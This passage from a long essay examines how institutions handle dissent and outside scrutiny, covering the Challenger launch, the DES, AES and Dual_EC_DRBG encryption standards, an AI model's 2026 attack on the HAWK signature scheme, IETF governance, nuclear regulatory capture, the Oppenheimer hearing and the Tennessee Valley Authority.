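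However, very little of the dissent in these cases needed a public audience. Thiokol's engineers had to reach one official in Washington, and Tizard had to reach Churchill. An organisation can keep secrets from outsiders and still let warnings circulate freely inside it. The hydrogen bomb is a harder case, because the objection was largely moral and political, and the advisers wanted citizens to hear it. *Scientist-Overlord* (Toulmin, 1962) took up Snow's complaint that governments settle such matters on the advice of scientists whose arguments voters never hear.

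Publicity changes what people say, sometimes for the worse. In their 1949 memorandum, the commissioners expected "irresponsible conjecture" and inflammatory speeches if Truman did not speak first, and a senator had already talked about the new bomb on television. Publicity can also make people more timid. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less disagreement with the chairman's proposals after learning in 1993 that transcripts of their meetings would become public.

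Argument also takes time. Radar is the strongest case for cutting debate short, since a committee still debating infrared detection in 1938 might not have had the radar stations working by 1940. The three months that Truman's advisers spent on the hydrogen bomb probably mattered much less, because nobody had a workable design until 1951. Postponing the *Challenger* launch until a warmer day would have done very little harm compared with losing the shuttle and its crew. The harm from delay varies so much that these cases have to be judged individually, not by a general objection to slow committees.

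### Which objections got through

Timing mattered most in the two wartime cases. Tizard and Franck were arguing against a conclusion that ministers or their advisers had already reached, and a good argument alone is not enough to reopen a settled question. The General Advisory Committee gave its advice while the question was still open, because the Commission had asked for it.

Objections also got through better when the objectors wrote their own case and someone passed it on in full. Truman's papers contained two signed statements from the scientists and separate opinions from the commissioners, so he could see exactly where they disagreed. By contrast, the panel's advice reduced the Chicago scientists' sixteen pages to a couple of sentences, and the Thiokol engineers' page was dropped altogether. In the latter two cases, the people passing on the objection had a stake in the answer. Compton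 was judging the proposal as well as delivering it, and the Marshall managers were responsible for the booster the engineers were complaining about.

A leader who listens to objections may still reject them. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to endorse the next flight of the shuttle *Discovery*, because foam could still break off the tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, heard their objections and overruled them. He said publicly that the crew could shelter on the space station if the foam did serious damage. The two men put their objections on record and did not appeal. *Discovery* flew in July and landed safely.

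## Open testing and open standards in computing

The engineers who doubted a shuttle launch had to persuade a manager, but someone who doubts an encryption method can sometimes prove that it is flawed. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key. A cryptographer who works out the key without being told it can publish the steps for anyone with a computer to repeat, so the cryptographer's rank and motives matter very little.

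Standards agencies can choose a cipher by open testing. The agency publishes its requirements and invites designs from anyone. Entrants publish exactly how their designs work, and rival entrants and other outsiders try to break them and publish what they find. The agency drops weak candidates over several rounds, so that the attackers can concentrate on fewer targets, and then makes the final choice itself. Publishing the design does not harm a good cipher, because cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an enemy will know the method and lack only the key.

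### DES and the Clipper chip

The US government adopted its first public cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. IBM designed it, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, advised on it in private. The government published the cipher but not the reasoning behind its design. Outsiders worried most about the key, which had only 56 bits, and about the cipher's central tables of numbers, which nobody would explain.

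A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, about 72 quadrillion, and an attacker with enough computers can try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work. Smid (2021), in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, recalls that a government workshop in 1977 judged 56 bits acceptable and 64 bits better, and that the cryptographers Martin Hellman and Whitfield Diffie continued to challenge the choice for years. In 1997 volunteers with thousands of computers found a DES key in 96 days. The next year a purpose-built machine found one in 56 hours. If that machine had searched the same share of possible 64-bit keys at the same speed, it would have taken 2⁸, or 256, times as long, about 20 months.

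Critics of the DES cipher were right that its key was too short but wrong to suspect that its tables had been weakened. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful method of attacking ciphers, which DES resisted unusually well. Don Coppersmith of IBM explained in 1994 that the designers had known of the technique twenty years earlier, had built the tables to withstand it, and had kept quiet after talking to the NSA. A 1978 Senate inquiry had found that the NSA also convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. The private advice therefore strengthened one part of the cipher and weakened another, and outsiders could not tell which.

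The Clipper chip project, which the government announced in April 1993, was much more secretive. The chip ran a classified NSA cipher called SKIPJACK, and the government would keep copies of the chips' keys so that agents with a court order could listen in. Since the public couldn't examine SKIPJACK, officials asked five outside experts to study it. The experts reported no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut, but Smid says few people changed their minds.

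In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the system around the cipher. Each encrypted call began with a block of data from which agents could recover the key. The receiving chip worked only if the block passed a check, but the check was just 16 bits long, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. This took 2¹⁶, or 65,536, attempts on average, which Blaze could run in well under an hour. The two callers then had strong encryption that the government couldn't open.

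The five experts had judged the SKIPJACK cipher correctly. After the government declassified it in 1998, cryptographers came close to breaking it but did not succeed. But officials had asked the experts only about the cipher, and the mistake was in another part of the scheme. Smid, who worked on encryption standards for the government at the time, wonders whether a larger community would have caught it. By 2001 hardly anyone was still pursuing the scheme.

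### The contest for a new cipher

By 1997, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets civilian encryption standards, needed to replace DES. It could not make companies use its choice, and after Clipper they had little reason to trust the agency. Smid, who was responsible for the project, describes involving the world's cryptographers as a trade in which both sides had to give something up. It was a form of co-optation, in which NIST let outsiders shape the result so that they would accept it.

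Outsiders influenced the requirements from the start. At a workshop in April 1997, 73 participants discussed the draft and asked for keys of 128 and 256 bits, long enough to remove the main complaint about DES. NIST issued the formal call in September. Entrants had to supply a full description, working software and an analysis of known attacks, and the winning cipher had to be free for anyone in the world to use. NIST had no money to pay for outside research, so it offered the winner honour and gave researchers who attacked the entries an interesting subject for papers.

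NIST received twenty-one entries for the Advanced Encryption Standard by the June 1998 deadline and rejected six as incomplete. The remaining fifteen teams came from twelve countries (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001, *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*). When the teams presented their ciphers that August, cryptographers in the audience immediately began proposing attacks. By the next conference, in Rome in March 1999, cryptographers had claimed attacks on five of the fifteen ciphers.

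For the stronger candidates, the discussion turned to the margin of safety. These ciphers repeat the same scrambling step many times, in what are called rounds. Analysts usually can't break the full cipher, so they attack versions with fewer rounds. If the best attack breaks 7 rounds of a 10-round cipher, the remaining 3 are the margin against better attacks in future. More rounds give a wider margin but make the cipher slower.

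At the end of the Rome meeting, participants filled in a form about which candidates should go forward. Rijndael, a cipher by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, had 77 votes for and 1 against, while LOKI97 had 1 for and 86 against. NIST treated the forms as unofficial, but the five ciphers with the best margins were the finalists it announced in August: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish.

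Some of the people who judged the ciphers had also entered their own. Truman had objected to the same conflict of interest in 1947, when scientists wanted to control research grants. It probably did less damage here, because an entrant who wanted to discredit a rival's cipher had to publish an attack that others could check. That protection works only when there are attacks to find. Nobody found a serious weakness in any of the five finalists, so the final choice depended on how to weigh speed, memory use, simplicity and margin of safety. The teams had an interest in the outcome, but NIST had no entry in the contest.

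During the last round, NIST received 37 conference papers and 136 sets of public comments. A team of its security staff read them and considered giving every cipher a numerical score, but decided against it because people disagreed about how to weigh the criteria and a formula would have hidden the disagreement. The team followed the large majority at the April 2000 conference who wanted a single winner, since companies would otherwise have had to build in several ciphers. On 2 October 2000 it chose Rijndael, which NIST published as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) on 26 November 2001.

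NIST worried throughout that the NSA might find a weakness in a candidate cipher and classify the finding. NIST would then have had to drop the cipher without saying why, which would have ruined the trust it was trying to build. Smid says that discussions with the NSA produced no good solution. NIST went ahead and hoped the problem would not arise, and it didn't.

AES has withstood attack for a quarter of a century. The best-known kind of shortcut attack on its 128-bit version still covers only 7 of the 10 rounds and needs an infeasible 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. But not all of NIST's contests have gone as well, so the contest format alone can't explain the success of AES. The five finalists were all good, and a sensible committee working in private might have picked one of them, but it would have had much more trouble convincing a French bank or a Japanese manufacturer to use it.

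### An unexplained constant

In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four methods for generating random numbers, which computers need to make cryptographic keys. The NSA had promoted one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. Its design was public, but the standard did not explain where two of the method's constants had come from.

The constants, P and Q, are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a number is easy, but working backwards to find the number isn't feasible. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it outputs s × Q with 16 bits removed, and uses s × P to produce its next secret number. Suppose that the person who picked the constants first chose a number e, and then set P = e × Q. That person can recover s × Q from the output by trying all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. Multiplying it by e gives e × s × Q, which is s × P, and this reveals the next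 secret number and every later output. Nobody else can feasibly find e from the published P and Q.

At a conference in August 2007, Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that anyone who knew a secret number related to the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard, could predict its output. They did not claim that anyone held such a number. NIST left the method in the standard, along with an optional procedure for users to generate their own constants. In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards and had got NIST to adopt one of its own. NIST then advised people to stop using the method, and dropped it in April 2014. By then Reuters had reported that the security company RSA accepted $10 million from the NSA to make the method the default in one of its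 products. RSA denied that it had knowingly put in a weakness.

Nobody has proved publicly that the NSA held the number e, but the case still shows the risk of publishing a design without the rest of open testing. Public scrutiny worked, since two researchers found the problem in their own time within about a year. But there were no competing designs, and no one at NIST had to answer the objection, so the 2007 warning had little effect until 2013.

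### What two years of review missed in HAWK

A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, would break the digital signatures that computers now use to check who sent a message or wrote a program. In 2022 NIST asked for additional signature schemes that could withstand such a machine, and again invited anyone to try to break the entries. On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of second-round evaluation, NIST advanced nine of them to a third round (*Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026).

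HAWK was the only one of the nine to use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its public key describes a very simple grid in disguise. The secret key undoes the disguise, and the scheme is safe as long as nobody else can recognise that the disguised grid has the same shape as the simple one.

On 28 July Anthropic, a company that develops AI models, published a cryptographic attack. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), an unreleased model called Claude Mythos Preview found and verified the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The model's supervisor knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly gave project management advice. Several copies of the model worked together, and one found a way to use the key idea after another had rejected it as infeasible.

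The attack depends on a symmetry of HAWK's lattice. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that anyone who found a suitable symmetry could recover the key by solving a much smaller problem, but they didn't have one that worked. Straznickas and Weis explain where the model found one in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. The numbers in HAWK's keys belong to a system with several built-in symmetries. Earlier attacks on schemes of this type had used complex conjugation, a kind of mirror reflection. The model used the symmetry that flips the sign of the number that generates the system. With it, an attacker can build a smaller lattice from the public key alone and use that lattice's shortest vectors to recover a working secret key.

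The attack reduced the estimated work of breaking HAWK-512, the smaller of the two sizes meant for real use, from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ basic operations. That is about four trillion times less work, but still far beyond any computer. The attack is practical against a third size, HAWK-256, which exists only as a practice target for attackers. The Hacker News (2026) estimates that it takes under four hours on one large server. Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June. They withdrew the scheme on 29 July because doubling the key size would restore its strength but remove the efficiency it was designed for.

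Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports Van Gent's view that two years of expert review had missed one step. Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said there that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green made a similar point that is less comfortable for his field. He wrote that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools that everyone had.

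The reviewers had identified the right area for further study. In the NIST report that promoted HAWK, Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) encouraged more work on the underlying lattice problem. They noted, in a passage quoted by Straznickas and Weis, that earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK's number system. But nobody was assigned that work. When a member of NIST's public forum asked what the report implied, another replied that the research community would have to do the analysis and NIST would adjudicate. The volunteers choose their own targets, so an unfashionable part of a candidate can go unexamined for a long time.

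An invented example illustrates how much surviving a review should count. Suppose half of all new designs have a hidden flaw, and two years of review finds 60 percent of these flaws. Of 100 designs, 50 are sound and 20 of the flawed ones survive, so a survivor still has a 20 in 70 chance of being flawed, or about 29 percent. If each further two years gave an independent 60 percent chance of finding a remaining flaw, ten years of review would reduce this to about 1 percent. But suppose the field's usual methods cannot detect one flaw in five. Ten of the 100 designs would then always survive such review, and a survivor's chance of being flawed would never fall below 10 in 60, or about 17 percent. Shared errors limit large committees in the same way. A new kind of reviewer, such as an AI model, helps most with the flaws that the usual methods miss.

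HAWK and SIKE, a candidate in NIST's earlier contest, were both broken late in the process. SC Magazine's *Post-quantum algorithm vulnerable to side channel attacks* reports that Belgian researchers broke SIKE in about an hour in 2022, using decades-old mathematics. NIST officials have said that each round of the process revealed some unforeseen weakness. For both HAWK and SIKE, the contest worked as intended, because the scheme was broken before anyone depended on it. Even so, reaching the third round does not guarantee that a scheme is secure.

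### The lattice papers of November 2026

Cryptographers had already had one false alarm about lattices. In April 2024 Yilei Chen, a researcher in Shanghai, published what looked like a fast quantum attack on the problems behind several of NIST's planned standards. Nobody knew whether the standards were safe until experts around the world found an error in the paper, which took eight days according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*.

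Anthropic tried a more orderly process for its next results. According to *松口气* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company shared them on 16 November with the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and companies. The panel published its *Initial Assessment* on 30 November, the same day Anthropic released its four papers.

The main paper described a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that NIST published in 2024. The algorithm's work grows much more slowly with key length than that of earlier attacks, so it needs less work than they do for long enough keys, but far more at the lengths in use. The panel called the resources it needs "galactic", according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. NPR's *Anthropic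 has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that it would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, a number with 302 digits, compared with about 80 digits for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The panel expected others to improve the attack soon, and thought the important question was whether improvements could ever extend to the real standards. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards meanwhile, because a quantum computer would break the old methods far more easily. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the panel also advised combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems in which one scheme "can be replaced quickly if the need arises". It also asked NIST to standardise a wider variety of methods. This is again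 the argument for parallel routes, except that here people would use the routes together. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST reaffirmed its confidence in its standards on 3 December.

The release went less smoothly. On 29 November Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer who had co-written the HAWK paper, posted a link to the panel's website. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that by midday the post had more than 1.9 million views and some users were speculating that Anthropic was about to announce a major finding in cryptography. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen the papers in advance, asked afterwards why it had fallen to "random folks like me" to tell the public that major cryptocurrencies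 were unaffected. The fortnight of private review allowed an expert opinion to arrive together with the papers, which is much better than eight days of doubt, but it also left time for rumours to spread once word got out.

The panel is young and informal. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and its website did not explain how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority, according to Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'*. Some members also have a stake in its conclusions. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, for instance, helped design both standards covered in the paper. That would be a serious objection if the public had to rely on the panel's judgment, but it matters less when the proofs are public and a graduate student who finds a better attack can publish it.

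Anyone can check Anthropic's results, but nobody outside the company can repeat the search that produced them, because Anthropic has not released the model. Chris Peikert, a lattice cryptographer on the panel, had asked the AI laboratories on 20 November to give academics access to their strongest models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. If a million dollars' worth of attacks by a strong model fail to break a scheme, users have a reason to trust it, but they never hear about those attacks if the laboratory publishes only its successes.

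Peikert's request is also relevant to who will be able to take part in testing in future. Open testing has long assumed that a clever outsider with a computer can take part on equal terms. If the best attacks come from models that a few companies keep private, the contests will still be formally open, but much of the real testing will depend on what those companies choose to examine.

### Kings, presidents and voting

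An agency decides the outcome of an encryption contest, but the internet's engineers have no such agency. A dispute over addresses in 1992 settled how they would make decisions without one. Every computer on the network needs a numerical address. The protocol in use, now called IPv4, had 32-bit addresses, which allowed about 4.3 billion of them. The network was growing so fast that some engineers expected the most useful blocks of addresses to run out within a few years.

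In June 1992 the Internet Architecture Board, a small group of senior engineers, met in Kobe, Japan, and recommended basing the next version of the Internet Protocol on CLNP, an existing protocol with much longer addresses. But CLNP came from a rival family of standards, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body whose working groups write the internet's standards, was still discussing several alternatives. Many IETF members were furious about the choice, and even more so about learning of it only afterwards. At the IETF's meeting in Massachusetts in July, the board withdrew its recommendation.

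David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who had led the internet's technical work for much of the 1980s, gave the Internet Engineering Task Force its motto in a talk: "We reject kings, presidents and voting. We believe in rough consensus and running code." Under rough consensus, a working group goes ahead when its chair judges that it has dealt with the serious objections, even if a few people still disagree. The chair doesn't decide by counting votes, partly because anyone can join and a company could send fifty employees. Running code means that designs have to work. A proposal can reach the highest status only after separate teams have used its written description to build versions that work with each other.

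The IETF also moved final approval of standards from the Internet Architecture Board to a steering group drawn from the IETF's own leadership, and a nominating committee began to choose the members of both bodies. The committee's voting members are picked by lot from volunteers who have attended recent meetings, which makes the committee hard to pack.

The board was responding to a real emergency and had a working design available. The IETF did not publish the first full specification of IPv6, which has 128-bit addresses, until December 1995. In the meantime, engineers found ways to hand out the old addresses more sparingly and to let a whole household or office share one, so the delay did no obvious harm. Nobody knows whether the world would have moved to CLNP any faster than it has moved to IPv6. But the board clearly misjudged its authority. It could recommend a protocol but couldn't make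 thousands of independent networks adopt one, and it had annoyed the people who would have to do the work.

### Open on paper

CLNP belonged to Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a project that the International Organization for Standardization began in the late 1970s. OSI was formally the more open effort, since national delegations took part, drafts went out for comment, and countries voted. TCP/IP, the family of protocols that runs the internet, grew out of research that the US Defense Department paid for, and a small group of the department's contractors made most of the early decisions. European governments backed OSI, and from 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy products that supported it.

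OSI still lost to TCP/IP. The historian Andrew Russell traces much of OSI's trouble to its openness. Every interested party could take part, including established computer makers such as IBM that had commercial reasons to protect their existing products. Committees settled disagreements by adding options, so two products could both follow the standard and still fail to communicate. Meanwhile, TCP/IP worked and came free with a popular version of the Unix operating system. Anyone could download its specifications, whereas the OSI documents cost money. By the mid-1990s the US government had dropped its requirement for OSI.

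In Russell's account, TCP/IP prevailed over OSI, but each was open in a different way. TCP/IP was open to use and testing, though a fairly closed group designed it. OSI let almost everyone take part in the design but had little running code for them to test. For this kind of technology, access to a working version seems to have mattered more than a role in designing it. Defense Department funding was also part of the reason for TCP/IP's success, since it supported the protocol for years before there were any commercial users.

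The internet's history includes one protocol change made by command. The managers of the Arpanet, the Defense Department's research network, set a deadline of 1 January 1983 for replacing its older protocol with TCP/IP. They briefly switched off the old protocol twice during 1982 to warn those who had not yet moved. A few hundred computers had to switch, and they did so within months.

The open process behind IPv6 produced a sound standard but had no means of making anyone adopt it. Thirty years after the first specification, close to half of Google's users reach it over IPv6, by the company's own count. The technology works, so the obstacle is incentives. A network that adopts IPv6 still has to run IPv4, because half the world can't be reached any other way. It pays for both systems, and the main benefit, retiring IPv4, comes only when nearly everyone else has moved, so each operator can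 reasonably wait.

A cipher spreads more easily than a network protocol such as IPv6, because two parties who both have AES can use it without waiting for anyone else. This explains much of why AES took over within a few years, although NIST had no more power to compel its use than the IETF has to compel the use of IPv6.

### Where open testing works

Openness worked well in these cases when testing took few resources. Attacking a cipher takes paper, a computer and some months of a clever person's time, and HAWK's designers even supplied a weakened version for people to practise on. Soviet engineers, by contrast, had to launch the N1 rocket to test it. AI models have now made it easier to search for attacks, but not to check them. Anthropic's model also found a faster attack on 7 rounds of AES in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was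 right. A full break of a scheme is easy to confirm because the attacker can produce the key. Subtler attacks need experts to check them, and experts are scarce. Outside testers of AI models face a harder version of this problem, since a model's failures are seldom as clear-cut as a recovered key.

Testers must also be free to publish. In the 1990s, NIST worried that a government codebreaker might keep an objection secret, but at least one government body has made its objections public. MATZOV, the Israeli military's encryption centre, audited the leading lattice schemes and estimated that three of them, including the ones that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA, were less secure than NIST required. It consulted NIST for some months, then released the audit for anyone to review.

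Publishing a flaw becomes dangerous once a system is in wide use. The attack on HAWK published in July 2026 was useful and put no users at risk, because nobody had deployed the scheme. On 2 December, three US agencies acknowledged that recent discoveries by AI companies have implications for encryption that people use today. They saw no immediate or widespread threat, but called for closer coordination among government, AI developers and the operators of critical infrastructure. Biometric Update reports that NIST urged organisations the next day to speed up their move to the new standards. If such a flaw were practical to exploit, publishing the details would help criminals attack banks long before the banks could replace their systems, while keeping the details secret would leave the public relying on whoever held them. Open testing is therefore safest before deployment. After deployment,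 how much anyone can safely publish depends on how quickly users can switch, so the panel's advice to make schemes replaceable matters for openness as well as security.

Finally, someone must have the authority to decide, and the people affected must accept that authority. NIST met both conditions when it chose Rijndael over four ciphers that were probably just as safe. The board at Kobe had formal authority but not acceptance, and no one has the authority to decide for IPv6. Those with authority also need a duty to answer criticism. NIST could have removed Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007, after two Microsoft researchers publicly showed how it could contain a back door, but its procedures did not oblige it to answer them.

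## How a small group gains control of a programme or its overseers

The NSA helped NIST write encryption standards while also working to break other countries' codes. An agency with two conflicting jobs will sometimes have to sacrifice one for the other, and its staff usually know which one their superiors care about more. An overseer can gradually be captured this way without a bribe or a conspiracy. The Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw American nuclear power from 1954, had the same problem on a much larger scale.

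### The agency that sold reactors and inspected them

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the bomb programme from the Army in 1947. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors and gave the Commission's five members two new duties: to encourage a civilian nuclear industry, and to license its reactors and protect the public from them. Congress had a practical reason for combining these duties, because nearly everyone who understood reactors worked for the Commission or its contractors, and a separate regulator would have had almost nobody to hire.

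The duties conflicted within two years. In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor, Fermi 1, on the shore of Lake Erie about 30 miles from Detroit. The Commission's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported in June that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commissioners kept the report private, but one of them, Thomas Murray, told a congressional committee about it. In August the others granted a construction permit anyway.

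The commissioners argued that the permit was conditional and that the companies would have to prove the reactor safe before they could run it. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1961. But by then the companies had spent tens of millions of dollars on the plant, which made a later refusal much harder. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

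Congress first tried to remedy this in 1957 by writing the advisory committee into law, requiring it to review every application for a power reactor, and making its reports public. Outsiders could then quote an independent opinion, but the same five commissioners still promoted and licensed the reactors.

In 1964 and 1965 the Commission had one of its laboratories update an estimate of the worst accident a power reactor could have. Reactors had grown, and the new figures were far worse than those the Commission had published in 1957. It did not publish the update, and outsiders obtained the papers only in 1973. The Commission's safety research also depended on the office developing new reactors, so its licensing staff had to ask that office for tests of existing designs. When engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model in 1970 and 1971, the water failed to reach the heated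 core. At public hearings that opened in January 1972 and ran for more than a year, engineers from the Commission's laboratories testified that they doubted its cooling rules.

In October 1974 Congress abolished the Commission. The licensing staff moved to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, and the research and promotion work went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The hearings had damaged the Commission's reputation, but the oil embargo of 1973 probably mattered as much, because the White House wanted one agency for energy research and a licensing office did not fit inside it.

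### What an inspector's silence is worth

The economist George Stigler gave the standard explanation of capture in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that industries seek out regulation and that, as a rule, it serves them. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors or keep prices high. A few companies that each stand to gain a lot will work harder to get these favours than millions of people who each lose a little will work to stop them.

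A hypothetical safety rule would cost five companies $100 million each and benefit 100 million households by $10 each. The country would gain $1 billion and lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. But each company could sensibly spend millions on lawyers and lobbyists to stop it, while a household that spends an hour reading about the rule has given up time worth most of its $10 benefit.

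Stigler tested the idea on state truck weight limits in the early 1930s. He found that the limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, and lower where railways depended on short hauls that trucks could take from them. Road quality also affected the limits, so the influence of these groups was not the only factor.

Stigler's theory fits the Atomic Energy Commission only in part. The Commission had largely created the nuclear industry and persuaded reluctant electricity companies to join it, so the industry did not need to win over its regulator. The commissioners had their own reasons for wanting reactors, and doubts about safety were an obstacle to building them.

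In "Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior" (1999), Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort explain why splitting an agency can help prevent corruption. In their model, each regulator learns something that a company would like to hide. A single regulator who learns everything knows what silence is worth to the company and can strike a deal. Two regulators who each learn a part can't tell what the company would pay, because that depends on what the other has found and will do. Some corrupt deals fall through as a result, so the government can keep its regulators honest more cheaply.

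In a simplified, invented version, a company would save $10 million if a fault in its plant stayed hidden. If only one inspector could report the fault, and asks for $3 million, $6 million or $9 million with equal probability to stay silent, the company gains by paying any of these prices, so the fault always stays hidden. If two inspectors could each report it, and each names one of the same prices without knowing the other's, the company gains by paying only when the two prices total less than $10 million. This is true of three of the nine equally likely combinations ($3 million twice, and $3 million with $6 million in either order), so the fault stays hidden one time in three.

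The protection disappears if the inspectors talk to each other, since they could agree to ask for $9 million and share it. Inspectors rarely take money in practice, but they may want a quiet life, a promotion or a later job in the industry. Separate agencies also duplicate work, and each knows less than a single agency would.

After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in March 1979, a presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the NRC after the 1974 split, and that the agency put licensing ahead of the safety of plants already running. Kemeny's group also thought that five commissioners could not manage the agency, and proposed replacing them with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. President Jimmy Carter instead kept the five commissioners and gave the chairman more power.

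### The Oppenheimer hearing

A group that can't win an argument inside a secret programme can sometimes remove the person who disagrees with it. People need a security clearance to see the work, and officials can withdraw that clearance without answering the person's argument.

By 1953 Robert Oppenheimer had left the committee that had advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but he kept his security clearance as a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission, on a contract that ran until 30 June 1954. Lewis Strauss, a financier who had pressed for the bomb while he was a commissioner, became the Commission's chairman in July 1953. That November William Borden, until recently chief of staff of the congressional atomic energy committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent.

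Most of the facts in the letter were old. Oppenheimer had Communist friends and relatives in the 1930s, and in 1943 he lied to security officers to protect a friend who had passed on a Soviet request for information. Groves had cleared him during the war, and the Commission had cleared him again in 1947, when Strauss was a member. But President Dwight Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets while they looked into the charge. On 21 December Strauss told Oppenheimer he could resign or ask for a hearing, and he asked for the hearing.

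Strauss influenced nearly every stage of what followed. He helped pick the three members of the hearing board and chose Roger Robb, the lawyer who presented the case against Oppenheimer. The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's telephone, listened to his conversations with his lawyers and sent Strauss reports. The board spent a week going through the FBI's files with Robb before the hearing opened on 12 April 1954. Oppenheimer's lawyer had no security clearance, so he couldn't read those files and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets.

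The board agreed that Oppenheimer was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June the commissioners upheld that decision by four votes to one. Strauss wrote the majority opinion. Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the five, dissented.

A fair hearing might have reached the same verdict, since Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied in 1943 and nobody has a right to advise the government. The timing suggests that the case was about more than his access to documents, because his contract had one day left to run and the Commission could have let it lapse. Other advisers could see from the verdict what unwelcome advice might lead to, though nobody can measure how many kept quiet as a result.

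On 16 December 2022, 68 years later, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the Commission's decision against Oppenheimer. Her department had inherited the Commission's records and powers. She found that the Commission had broken its own rules and that the process had been unfair, but she did not retry the case. Oppenheimer had died in 1967. In June 1959 the Senate had rejected Strauss, Eisenhower's nominee for commerce secretary, by 49 votes to 46, partly over the Oppenheimer case.

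Officials tried to prevent the misuse of security clearances by improving procedure. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled for William Greene, an engineer who had lost his job after the Defense Department withdrew his clearance on the word of people he never saw. The following year Eisenhower gave employees of government contractors the right to a hearing and, with exceptions, to question the witnesses against them. But in 1988, in a case about a Navy employee, the Court held that an outside board could not review the substance of a clearance decision. These procedures make it harder to use clearances against opponents, but the executive branch still decides who may see secrets.

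### Grass roots in the Tennessee Valley

The sociologist Philip Selznick found a weakness in opening a programme to outsiders as a protection against people like Strauss. He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor farming region. The agency's leaders said they worked through local institutions, which they called the grass-roots method. *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) examines which local institutions those were.

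The Tennessee Valley Authority relied on the state agricultural colleges and their county agents for its farm programme. They had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which spoke mostly for better-off farmers. The Authority gave the colleges money and a leading part in the programme in return for local support and people who knew the area. Selznick found that the colleges' views then spread into the rest of the Authority. The Authority neglected the black colleges, and its farm staff opposed the Farm Security Administration, the New Deal agency that helped poor farmers and tenants. Under pressure from its farm staff, the Authority also gave up its plan to keep wide strips of public land around its reservoirs.

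Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organisation brings outsiders into its leadership to head off threats to itself. He distinguished between sharing power and sharing only the work or the appearance of power. The TVA set up many committees of local citizens, who helped to carry out plans but seldom changed them. The colleges gained influence because the agency needed their cooperation.

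The bargain may have been a good one. Private electricity companies were fighting the agency in Congress and the courts, and the farm lobby's support probably helped it survive. Selznick acknowledged this. He objected that the agency's talk of democracy kept poor farmers from knowing that their interests had been bargained away.

Congress later tried to make such bargains visible. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise federal agencies to have a fair balance of views, announce their meetings, hold most of them in public and keep records anyone can read. The act does not apply when an official telephones a company for its opinion, because that does not set up a committee.

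### Nearly a thousand participants and a few companies

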